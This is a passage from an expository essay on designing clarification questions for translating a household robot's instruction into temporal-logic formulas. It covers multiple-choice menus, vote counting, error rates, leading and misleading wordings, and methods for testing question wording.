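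Hu and colleagues also asked eight people who regularly analyse data to try both the conversation and the multiple-choice version, with three questions each. On scales from 1 to 7, multiple choice had lower average ratings than conversation for effort (2.63 versus 3.50) and frustration (2.00 versus 2.88). Confidence in the result was nearly the same, at 5.38 for multiple choice and 5.25 for conversation. Participants said the previews of result tables helped them choose, so some of the benefit may have come from the previews rather than the format. A program for the kitchen rule could likewise show a sample day beside each option. The study reports no accuracy figures, and eight people are too few to support firm conclusions.

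A menu can also show people readings they hadn't considered. Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2026), in *PleaSQLarify*, describe a tool that asks about one feature of a query at a time, chosen by expected information gain, and shows contrasting alternatives. In their study with twelve participants, the tool helped people recognise interpretations they hadn't expected. The paper also cites research by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues in which non-experts strongly preferred picking from options to writing detailed specifications. That preference is a good reason to offer options, but it doesn't show that the answers people pick are right.

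Coding assistants have started to use similar menus. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a plugin for Claude Code that shows developers the choices their request leaves open, along with the alternatives. The plugin uses semantic checks and runs code to find the choices that matter, much as the kitchen program looks for distinguishing traces. The paper leaves the effect on developers' effort to future work.

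Simulated users can make multiple choice look better than it is if the options give away the answer. In *Build-and-Find* (2026), language models answered eight questions about code they couldn't see. They were right in all 48 attempts with answer options and in 13 of 48 without them. This doesn't undermine Hu and colleagues' comparison, because their simulated user already had the right answers, but it would matter in a test where a model has to guess what the person wanted.

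### When the right rule is missing

Suppose the person wants ¬k W (c ∧ ¬k), and the program describes the four candidates in words and requires the person to choose one. The person will probably pick φ2 or φ4, since each gets part of the rule right. But φ2 lets the robot drive into the kitchen to charge, and φ4 makes it charge even on days when it stays out of the kitchen. Either way the session seems to have succeeded, and nobody finds out that the list lacked the right formula.

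The answer "none of these" sends the problem back to the translator but doesn't on its own show what was wrong. The answers yes, yes and no on the form are more useful because they give the translator three labelled traces for its next attempt. Three noes on the form also differ from "none of these", because they reject three behaviours, and a rule that forbids all three can still be on some other list.

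*AmbiSQL* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adds two options to every multiple-choice question. "Others" lets the user type an answer that isn't on the list, and "Abstain" lets them skip a question that has nothing to do with what they want. After the user answers, the tool checks the clarified request for new ambiguities, which is especially important for "Others" because a typed answer such as "only after charging" may need clarifying too. Ding and colleagues present the tool with 40 example queries but report no user study.

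Incomplete lists were common in Hu and colleagues' tests. o4-mini found every ambiguous phrase and all its readings in only 30.55% of tasks, and the best of the 23 models they tested did so in 61.09%. Their databases averaged more than 130 tables, so listing the readings of a short household instruction should be easier. Still, a designer can't assume that the right reading will be on the list.

People may not use "none" when they should. Prasad and colleagues showed 50 people a list of regular expressions for dates, all of them wrong, and let them answer that none was correct. Only 13 did, while 32 picked a wrong expression and five were unsure. Prasad and colleagues suspect that people guessed because the expressions were long and took too much work to read.

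People also make the opposite mistake of answering "none" when the list contains a correct expression. Seven of the 50 people who had only the list did this on the problem about words made of a and b. This usually does less harm than a wrong choice, because it adds another round of questions but doesn't leave the robot with a bad rule.

### What to do with "unsure"

A person may answer "unsure" because they don't understand the question, haven't decided, or don't care, and the program should respond differently in each case. It can reword a confusing question and return later to one the person hasn't decided. If the person doesn't care, either rule is fine and the program has nothing left to ask. A separate "doesn't matter" button would distinguish that answer from the other two.

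PICK has a single "unsure" option, which marks the behaviour as seen but doesn't change any votes. The person can carry on with other examples and return to that behaviour later. Some of Prasad and colleagues' participants used this option.

If the person never decides, the program can sometimes choose the stricter rule. Suppose they reject {}, accept {c} and are unsure about {c,k}, which leaves φ1 and φ4. Every trace that φ4 accepts also satisfies φ1, so a robot that follows φ4 satisfies both, provided it has a charger outside the kitchen.

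This doesn't always give a good result. If the person is unsure about {c} instead, and accepts {c,k}, φ1 and φ3 remain. φ3 is stricter, but it would require the robot to enter the kitchen on a day when it has no reason to go there. φ1 allows that visit without requiring it, and the person probably wouldn't want it. The program should ask again before it adopts a rule that makes the robot do something extra.

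### How PICK counts votes

PICK keeps two scores for each candidate. When the person accepts a behaviour, every candidate that accepts it gets an upvote and every candidate that rejects it gets a downvote. When the person rejects a behaviour, the candidates that accept it get a downvote, but those that reject it get no upvote. A candidate therefore can't win unless the person accepts at least one behaviour that it accepts, even if the person rejects what the others allow.

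For a person who means φ1, the first three judgements give these votes:

| Judgement | Upvotes | Downvotes |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects {} | none | φ2 |
| Accepts {c} | φ1, φ2, φ4 | φ3 |
| Accepts {c,k} | φ1, φ2, φ3 | φ4 |

PICK removes a candidate only after two downvotes, so all four candidates remain and the person has to judge more behaviours. If one downvote were enough, only φ1 would remain. Three more traces, `{}; {}`, `{}; {c}` and `{}; {c,k}`, split the candidates exactly as the first three do. After six correct answers, the other candidates have two downvotes each and φ1 has four upvotes, which is the minimum for selection in Prasad and colleagues' studies, although the default is one.

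The first pilot studies, on regular expressions, used a threshold of one, and many participants eliminated every candidate. This can happen because PICK keeps testing the last candidate until it has enough upvotes, so a late mistake can remove it. When Prasad and colleagues raised the threshold to two, the share of participants left with no candidate fell noticeably. They give an average of 27%, with a minimum of 4% and a maximum of 52%. These figures seem to be the size of the drop, though the wording is not entirely clear.

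Some of that drop may not be an improvement, because a higher threshold also makes it harder to reject a list with no correct candidate.

A fixed threshold of two can also be impossible to reach. The regular expressions `a*` and `a+` differ only on the empty string, so the person can never judge two different examples that separate them. PICK then lowers the threshold to the number of distinguishing examples. It wouldn't do so for φ1 and φ2, which disagree about `{}`, `{}; {}`, `{}; {}; {}` and so on forever. But all of these examples show the same idle robot, so counting the second judgement as another vote overstates the evidence it adds.

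### How often a wrong answer removes the right formula

Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and a single answer against a candidate removes it. A person who means φ1 has to answer three questions, and φ1 survives only if all three answers are right:

1 − 0.9³ = 1 − 0.729 = 27.1%

So the program loses the right formula more than a quarter of the time, even though nine out of ten answers are correct. The risk is lower for candidates that need fewer questions. Under the same assumptions, the next table compares asking the questions one at a time, in the order {}, {c,k}, {c}, with using the form.

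| Intended formula | One at a time: wrong formula | Form: wrong formula | Form: pattern that fits no candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 27.1% | 24.3% | 2.8% |
| φ2 | 10.0% | 9.9% | 17.2% |
| φ3 | 27.1% | 9.9% | 17.2% |
| φ4 | 19.0% | 9.9% | 17.2% |

The form helps a lot with φ3 and φ4, because many mistakes produce one of the four answer patterns that fit no candidate, so the program can ask again. It hardly helps with φ1, whose correct answers are no-yes-yes. Changing any one of them gives the answers for φ2, φ3 or φ4, so the program can't detect a mistake in just one answer. With φ2, the form wrongly reports a problem with the list in 17.2% of cases and barely reduces wrong formulas.

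An error rate of 10% may be too low, since the low end of Danas and colleagues' estimate, 75% correct judgements, would mean an error rate of 25%. Many evaluations avoid the issue by simulating a user who is always right. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) acknowledges that real users may answer wrongly and leaves tests with such users to future work.

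An "unsure" button could lower the error rate by giving people an alternative to guessing. If half of the wrong answers became "unsure", each judgement would be wrong 5% of the time and the chance of losing φ1 would fall from 27.1% to 14.3%. The program would have to ask some questions again, including some that people would have guessed correctly.

Repeating the questions also helps. Suppose the program asks about each of the three behaviours twice and removes a candidate only after two answers against it. φ1 is then lost only if at least two of the six answers are wrong:

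1 − 0.9⁶ − 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵ = 11.4%

All six answers are right 53.1% of the time, which leaves φ1 as the only candidate. In another 35.4% of cases, exactly one answer is wrong, so φ1 and one other candidate survive and the program has to ask again.

This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that mistakes are independent. A person who looks at {} and thinks the robot will charge later will probably think the same about {}; {}. If the second answer always repeats the first, the chance of losing φ1 returns to 27.1%, and the three extra questions have not helped. Changing the form of the question the second time is better. After showing a picture of the idle robot, the program can ask "Must the robot charge at some point?", which the same person is more likely to answer correctly.

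## Misleading and leading questions

The wording or layout of a question can lead a sincere and attentive person to give an answer that removes the intended formula. A question is misleading if an ordinary reader would understand it differently from how the program interprets it. A question is leading if the reader understands it correctly but its wording or layout makes one answer more likely, whatever the reader wants.

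A question can be misleading or leading without being both. The wordings below all concern {c,k}, in which the robot charges in the kitchen before it has charged anywhere else. The program removes φ4 after a yes and the other three candidates after a no.

| Wording | Misleading? | Leading? |
|---|---|---|
| "Suppose the robot has neither charged nor been in the kitchen today. May it go in if it starts charging there at once?" | No | No |
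| The same, followed by "That would be sensible, wouldn't it?" | No | Yes |
| "The robot charges and is in the kitchen. Is that all right?" | Yes | No |
| "The robot charges and is in the kitchen. That's fine, isn't it?" | Yes | Yes |

The wording in the third row doesn't push the person towards a yes, but it is too loose, because someone who means φ4 may picture the robot charging in the hall first. With the wording in the second row, the same person knows exactly what the robot would do but has to contradict the question to say no.

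The two faults also harm different people. The misreading in the third row does not harm someone who means φ1, because φ1 allows both the behaviour they picture and the one the question was meant to describe. A push towards yes affects everyone whose honest answer is no.

The faithfulness check described earlier can't detect a leading question, because a phrase like "isn't it?" adds nothing to the formula. It also misses a misunderstanding if the translator reads the sentence literally and people don't.

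### Five misleading wordings

| Fault | Bad wording | Repaired wording |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the ambiguous word | "Must the robot stay out of the kitchen until it has charged?" | "Must the robot charge at some point?" |
| Presupposes a candidate | "When the robot goes into the kitchen after charging, does it matter where it charged?" | "Suppose the robot has neither charged nor been in the kitchen today. May it go in if it starts charging there at once?" |
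| Omits the decisive fact | "Suppose the robot stays out of the kitchen all day. Is that all right?" | "Suppose the robot stays out of the kitchen all day and never charges. Is that all right?" |
| Offers two options as if they were all | "Should the robot charge in the hall or in the kitchen?" | "Where may the robot's first charge of the day take place: only outside the kitchen, only in the kitchen, or in either place?" |
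| Confuses "may" with "must" | "Can the robot go into the kitchen once it has charged?" | "Must the robot go into the kitchen at some point, even if it has nothing to do there?" |

**Repeating "until"** gives the person their own instruction back, so they say yes whichever candidate they mean.

A **presupposition** is something a question takes for granted, so that both yes and no seem to accept it. The example takes for granted that the robot will go into the kitchen, which only φ3 requires. A program like ClarifyGPT adds each question and answer to the original request before translating again, so it would pass that assumption on to the translator whatever the person said. The wording also hides the important case of a robot that charges in the kitchen, because that robot is already there and doesn't "go into the kitchen after charging". Someone who means φ4 may think only of chargers in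 other rooms, answer that the place doesn't matter, and so eliminate φ4.

There is some evidence that false presuppositions do less harm when a robot asks the question. *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track*, a news report, describes an experiment in which interviewers mentioned objects that hadn't been in a scene and later asked witnesses about them. When the interviewers were human, the witnesses' recall was 40 per cent less accurate than that of people who hadn't received the false information, but the false information had no effect when a NAO robot read the same script. However, the witnesses could check the questions against their memory of the scene, which a person can't do when asked about a case they have never thought about, such as days without a kitchen visit.

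**Omitting the decisive fact** leaves the person to fill it in. In the example, the question is meant to describe {}, but a person who means φ1 or φ4 may assume that the robot charged as usual, which makes the day acceptable. If so, they say yes, and the program keeps only φ2. People are especially likely to assume charging because they told the robot to do it.

**Offering two options as if they were the only ones** causes the same trouble as the menus of behaviours described earlier. Someone who means φ1 doesn't mind where the robot charges but still has to pick one place. In the repaired version, φ1, φ2 and φ3 all give the answer "in either place", and φ4 gives "only outside the kitchen". No candidate gives "only in the kitchen", so that answer would show that the list of candidates is incomplete.

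"May" and "must" are different tests on a formula. The robot may do something if at least one trace that the formula accepts includes it, and must do it if every accepted trace does. All four candidates accept {c}; {k}, so they all allow a kitchen visit, but only φ3 requires one. If the program treats a yes to "Can the robot go in?" as evidence for φ3, almost everyone will end up with a robot that must visit the kitchen.

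"Should" is worse than either word because a "no" is ambiguous. If the question is "Should the robot charge in the kitchen?", "no" could mean that the robot needn't charge there or that it mustn't, and only the second meaning supports φ4.

### What "until" implies

People often mean more than they say, and linguists call the additional meaning an implicature. Gordon's *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic* gives the example "I got on my horse and I rode into the sunset." Most readers understand that the riding came second, although "and" doesn't specify the order. The usual test for an implicature is to try to cancel it. "I got on my horse, and earlier I rode into the sunset" is odd but not contradictory, so the order was only implied.

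Gordon's example sentences don't include "until", but the same test works on the kitchen instruction:

- "Don't enter the kitchen until you have charged, and you may not need to go in at all." This isn't contradictory, so the instruction only implies a later visit.
- "Don't enter the kitchen until you have charged, but don't bother charging if you have nothing to do there." This isn't contradictory either, so the obligation to charge may also be only an implicature.

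The first result explains where φ3 comes from. If the speaker wanted the robot never to enter the kitchen, "Don't enter the kitchen" would have been enough. Adding "until you have charged" sets an end to the ban, and the speaker has little reason to do that unless the robot is going to enter afterwards. A listener, or a language model trained on what people write, can easily treat that expectation as a requirement.

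The two results together favour φ2 as the literal meaning. But the test shows only what the sentence leaves open, and people do intend their implicatures. Someone who says this to a robot with a nearly empty battery probably does want it to charge. So the program shouldn't use the test to remove φ1 or φ3. It should ask about charging and visiting, and state each requirement explicitly.

To see how often implied meaning causes errors, Gordon re-examined the formulas that people wrote in the last two rounds of *Little Tricky Logic*, in which the sentences had already been reworded for clarity. Each participant translated five English sentences about coloured lights. Gordon judged that an implied meaning, or confusion between a general rule and a single occasion, could at least partly explain 12 of the 25 student mistakes and 12 of the 15 expert mistakes.

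The most common problem, which Gordon's table lists for 10 student mistakes and 8 expert ones, was telling whether a sentence describes a habit or a single occasion. "The door will open when you approach" could be about every approach or just the next one. The kitchen instruction has the same ambiguity, since one charge may be enough for the day or the robot may have to charge before each visit. Asking "Is one charge enough for several visits?" resolves it, unlike asking "Must the robot charge before it goes into the kitchen?"

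Other mistakes involved hearing an order in "and". For "The red light is on in exactly one state", one expert wrote ¬r U (r ∧ G ¬r), where r means that the red light is on. That formula can never be true because it requires the light to be on and off at the same step. The correct version is ¬r U (r ∧ X G ¬r), which requires the light to be off from the next step onwards. The expert may have read "and" as "and then", as readers do when they take "The robot charges and is in the kitchen" to describe two events in sequence.

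These figures are uncertain. Gordon coded the mistakes alone, although with a second review several weeks later, and acknowledges that some may have been random slips. The expert total may be nearer 10 than 12, because for one sentence the table attributes four mistakes to these causes but lists only two category labels. The participants were also writing formulas rather than answering clarification questions. Someone answering a clarification question doesn't have to decide whether to formalise an implicature, but they may still answer the implied question instead of the literal one.

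### How a question pushes an answer

All the wordings in this table are meant to find out whether the robot must charge on a day when it stays out of the kitchen.

| Kind of push | Leading version | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| A statement to confirm | "The robot must charge every day. Correct?" | "Must the robot charge every day, or may it skip a day when it stays out of the kitchen?" |
| A favoured option | "Charge every day" is first on the list, with its box already ticked | The same options in random order with no box ticked |
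| The program's guess | "You probably want it to charge every day. Is that right?" | The question without the guess |
| Loaded wording | "Should the robot waste electricity on charging when nobody needs it?" | "Should the robot charge on days when it stays out of the kitchen?" |

**Statements to confirm.** Survey researchers call the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says acquiescence. *Three and 4 year old childrens response tendencies to various interviewers* (2016) discusses research on an extreme form in young children. The tendency of three- and four-year-olds to say yes correlated with their verbal ability and self-control. Three-year-olds also answered yes/no questions faster than six-year-olds, which suggests that they say yes on impulse. Social pressure may play a part among older preschoolers.

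The figures for children can't be applied to adults, but adults can also be in a hurry or want to be agreeable. A hurried person needs a question that takes equal effort to answer yes or no, and someone who wants to be agreeable needs one where answering no doesn't sound like a complaint.

Participants in Siu and colleagues' study favored the answer "valid", and results in Duan and colleagues' study were poor with a single paraphrase. Both findings are consistent with adults tending to agree, but careless reading would have much the same effect.

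The order of the options may affect which one a person chooses. On a screen, they may take the first option that seems acceptable and stop reading. If a robot reads the list aloud, the last option may be the easiest to remember. Order is especially likely to matter for the kitchen candidates, because someone who pictures only the usual plan of charging first will find all four acceptable.

If a box is already ticked, there is also no way to tell whether a person who presses "Continue" agreed with the option or ignored it. nl2spec's drop-down menus have a similar problem. They suit an expert who is checking a translation, but they aren't a neutral way to ask what somebody meant.

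Loaded wording can bias the user's answer. A question about charging on an idle day could use the phrase "waste electricity", which encourages the user to object, or "keep itself ready for work", which encourages the user to approve. A language model that writes questions may add such phrases to make the questions sound natural. The program can instruct the model to use only the facts in the formulas and the trace, though this makes the questions duller.

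A leading question makes the answer it pushes toward weaker evidence and the other answer stronger evidence. Suppose the program shows {} with the caption "That's all right, isn't it?", and φ2, the only candidate that accepts {}, has a probability of 0.4. Also suppose that 95% of people who accept {} say yes, but so do 40% of those who reject it. The table compares this with a neutral question that both groups answer correctly 85% of the time.

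| | Neutral | Leading |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of φ2 after a yes | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Probability of φ2 after a no | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Expected information gain | 0.38 bits | 0.26 bits |

So the question loses about a third of its value. If the program doesn't account for the push, it also assigns φ2 a probability of 79% after a yes, when the correct figure is 61%.

### When the program shows its own guess

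A program that already has probabilities for the candidates could show the person the most probable one, but people may accept the suggestion without checking it. Most participants in Prasad and colleagues' study chose a wrong date pattern from a list that didn't recommend any pattern, so even more people might choose a wrong one if the program highlighted it.

Including more information in a question may also improve the answers. *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses* (Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso, 2009) examined how the content of a robot's question changes the accuracy of the replies. *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data* (Rosenthal and Dey, 2010) continued this work with features that earlier systems had often included in their questions: the program's uncertainty, the amount and level of context, a predicted answer and a request for feedback.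 It proposed that some combination of these makes answers most accurate.

In one of their two studies, users of a program that recognises activities labelled their own data. In the other, people sorted a stranger's emails into folders and judged how interruptible strangers were during various work activities. The researchers compared these answers with the strangers' own reports. The first study is closer to the kitchen case, where the person is the authority on what they want. People sorting a stranger's emails have to guess, so they have more reason to rely on a machine's prediction.

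Designers can't rely on intuition alone to decide what information to include. In later experiments, people answered a toy robot's questions about shapes and a mobile robot's questions about its location. The same combination of information produced the most accurate answers in both, and it outperformed the combination that human-robot interaction specialists had predicted would be best.

A simple model helps to show when a guess is useful. Let a be the person's accuracy without the guess, g the accuracy of the guess and e the share of people who just repeat it. The overall accuracy is then:

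e · g + (1 − e) · a

Copying the guess improves accuracy only when the guess is more accurate than the person (g > a). Suppose people are right 85% of the time without a guess and 30% of them copy the guess.

| Accuracy of the guess | Accuracy without showing it | Accuracy with the guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85% | 77.5% |
| 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 95% | 85% | 88% |

With the translator's probabilities from earlier, the best guess about {} is that the person will reject it, and this guess has only a 60% chance of being right. Showing the guess would make the answers worse. A clarification program asks mainly when it is uncertain, so many of its guesses will be like this.

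Even if the program's guesses are good overall, accuracy drops from 85% to 59.5% when a guess is wrong, which is when the person's input matters most. The averages don't show this drop.

The program may also count its own guess twice. Suppose it shows the guess that {} is unacceptable, and the person agrees by answering no. If the program treats this as an independent answer with 85% accuracy, it lowers φ2 from 0.4 to 0.11. The correct figure is 0.23, because 30% of people would have answered no whatever they thought.

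The calculation leaves out that a guess may help people understand the question. Someone who hadn't noticed the issue may answer more accurately after reading "The program assumes that the robot may skip charging if it stays out of the kitchen." If so, a rises, and even a wrong guess can help, as long as people feel free to reject it. A statement of confidence such as "90% sure" doesn't explain anything about the rule and mostly gives people a reason to agree.

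If the program asks first and then shows the consequence, it can keep most of the explanatory benefit without pushing the person toward an answer. For example, after a no to {}, it could add, "So the robot will charge every day, even if it never goes into the kitchen. Do you want to keep that rule?" This still asks the person to confirm a statement, but the program has already recorded an answer that the statement couldn't influence. If the person changes their mind, the program should ask again in another way before it removes anything.

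### Questions that imply the robot is willing

A clarification question can mislead people about what the robot is willing to do, even when they understand the options. If a person says "Punch the student" and the robot replies "Do you mean Alice or Bob?", it sounds willing to punch one of them. This can happen even if the robot has a rule against punching anybody, because many dialogue systems ask for clarification before they check whether the action is allowed. If the robot later refuses to punch Alice, it still hasn't corrected the suggestion that it might punch Bob.

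Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested this with 58 people on Mechanical Turk. Everyone watched a video that introduced a Pepper robot in a laboratory and then rated, from 1 to 7, how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer. They also rated how permissible the robot would consider it. One group of 29 then saw a person tell the robot to inspect "the computer", and the other 29 saw a person tell it to knock "the computer" over. In both videos the robot asked whether it should do this to the one on the left or the one on the right. The participants then gave both ratings again.

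Both ratings rose about one standard deviation more in the knock-over group than in the inspection group. The Bayes factors were 331.1 for the robot's supposed view and 309.6 for the participants' own view. A Bayes factor of 331.1 means the data are 331.1 times as likely if the groups differ as they are if the groups don't.

The second result is more surprising because the participants themselves seem to have become more tolerant. But the groups had heard different commands as well as different questions. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the person's request, or simply hearing again about knocking over a computer, could have caused the change.

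*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2022) largely removed this problem. All 80 participants saw the same person ask the robot to steal "the cash box". One group then saw the robot ask whether the person meant the green box or the red one, and the other saw it explain that it couldn't steal either because stealing was forbidden.

| Measure | Direction of the difference | Bayes factor |
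|---|---|---|
| How permissible the robot would consider the theft | Lower after the refusal | 12,924.4 |
| How permissible participants considered it | Lower after the refusal | 18.7 |
| How appropriate the reply was | Higher after the refusal | 7,691.4 |
| How intelligent the robot seemed | Higher after the refusal | 797.6 |

The request can't explain these differences. It still isn't clear whether the question weakened the participants' objection to stealing or the refusal strengthened it, because nobody gave ratings before the video and no group saw the request without a reply. The video with the question also ended before the robot would have refused. The evidence that people misjudge the robot is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they change their own standards. Participants in both experiments watched brief videos and gave ratings straight afterwards, so the results don't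 show whether any change lasts or affects what people do.

Jackson and Williams explain the effect with two of the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which say that people should ask only for relevant information and no more than they need. If the robot is going to refuse anyway, it doesn't need to know which cash box the person meant. When it asks, listeners assume it has a reason, and the obvious one is that it may obey.

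Their remedy is to simulate every reading of the command before replying. If several readings are permissible and feasible, the robot asks only about those. If only one is, the robot says it is assuming that reading and starts work. If none is, it explains why. They also mention a version in which the robot waits for confirmation of the single remaining reading, which is better for a temporal rule that the robot will follow for months.

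The kitchen program can run a similar check before it shows a trace. Suppose the household has already forbidden the robot to charge in the kitchen because of the fire risk. Showing a picture of {c,k} and asking "Is this all right?" would suggest that the ban no longer applies. If the program adds the ban to its map of what the robot can do, φ1 and φ4 become equivalent, as they are when the charger is in the hall, so the program has nothing to ask. If the new instruction might be meant to replace the ban, the question should mention the ban, as in "You said the robot must never charge in the kitchen. Does that still apply?"

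### Testing the wording

Designers can't find all these faults by reading the questions, because they already know what the questions are supposed to mean. Four tests use people's answers instead.

| Test | What it detects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed polarity | A tendency to say yes or no whatever the question, and some misreadings | A second group of participants, or an extra question for each person |
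| Shuffled options | A preference for a position in the list | Almost nothing, but a list with a natural order becomes harder to read |
| A repeat in the other medium | A sentence that people misread, or a picture with a distracting detail | An extra question for each difference |
| A known target | Both faults, and which candidates they affect | A study with recruited participants and carefully written briefs |

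**Reversed polarity** means asking two versions of a question, where "yes" to one means the same as "no" to the other. One group could get "Must the robot charge at some point during the day?" and the other "May the robot go the whole day without charging?" If everyone understands the questions and answers honestly, the two groups' shares of "yes" answers should add up to 100%, apart from chance variation.

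Suppose instead that a share e of people say yes to anything, and let r be the share of the others who think that charging is compulsory. The two groups then say yes this often:

first version: e + (1 − e) · r

second version: e + (1 − e) · (1 − r)

The shares of people who say yes to the two versions sum to 1 + e, where e is the share who always say yes. If 70% say yes to the first version and 45% to the second, e is 15%. Among the remaining people, about 65% want compulsory charging.

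This takes many participants. With 50 people in each group, the 15% estimate has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way, so the true value could easily be zero. With 200 in each group, the margin is about nine points. Misreading one version can also change the sum, so the designer still has to find out which fault is responsible. The reversed version should use plain opposites, such as "must" and "may ... without", because a question like "Mustn't the robot not charge?" would mainly test whether people can follow a double negative.

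**Shuffling** shows each person the options in a random order. With four options and no preference for a position, each position should get 25% of the choices. If the first position gets 34%, about 12% of people may be picking the first option regardless of its content, since 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34. Misleading wording moves with its option, so this test won't find it.

Shuffling also doesn't correct an individual answer. A person who always picks the first option still gets a rule they didn't deliberately choose, though it is no longer always the one the translator ranked highest. For options with a natural order, such as deadlines from two steps to eight, reversing the whole list for half the participants is better than shuffling.

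**Repeating a question in the other medium** works within a single session. The pair suggested earlier was the picture of the idle robot and "Must the robot charge at some point?" The right answers to these two are opposites under every candidate, so anyone who says yes to both has contradicted themselves. The test can catch people who habitually say yes as well as misreadings.

A contradiction between two answers doesn't show which one is wrong. The person may have misread the sentence or objected to a detail in the picture, so the program should keep all the affected candidates and ask a third question. Answers that agree may both be wrong for the same reason. For instance, if neither version makes clear that the day has ended, a person may assume that the robot can charge tomorrow.

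**Testing with a known target** is the only one of these methods that measures accuracy directly. The designer gives each participant a rule to represent, asks the question, and compares the answer with the one the rule requires. With several targets, the pattern of mistakes helps identify the fault. The next table shows this for "Suppose the robot stays out of the kitchen all day. Is that all right?", which the program uses to ask about {}.

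| Target | Correct answer for {} | If people assume that the robot has charged | If the wording pushes towards yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | no | yes | more yes answers than there should be |
| φ2 | yes | yes | yes |
| φ3 | no | no | more yes answers than there should be |
| φ4 | no | yes | more yes answers than there should be |

The φ3 row separates the two explanations. People with that target want a kitchen visit, so they should reject the day whether or not the robot has charged. If they also say yes too often, the wording is probably leading them to say yes. If only the φ1 and φ4 groups say yes too often, people are probably assuming that the robot has charged.

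The difficulty is telling participants what their target is. The original instruction doesn't help because it fits all four. A brief such as "The robot must charge every day" lets people answer "Must the robot charge at some point?" by matching the words, without understanding the rule. One solution is to show participants acceptable and unacceptable days until they can sort new ones correctly, and then ask the verbal question. This takes longer, and some people will drop out or learn the wrong rule. For a demonstration question, the brief should be in words instead, such as a short story about why the owner wants the robot charged.
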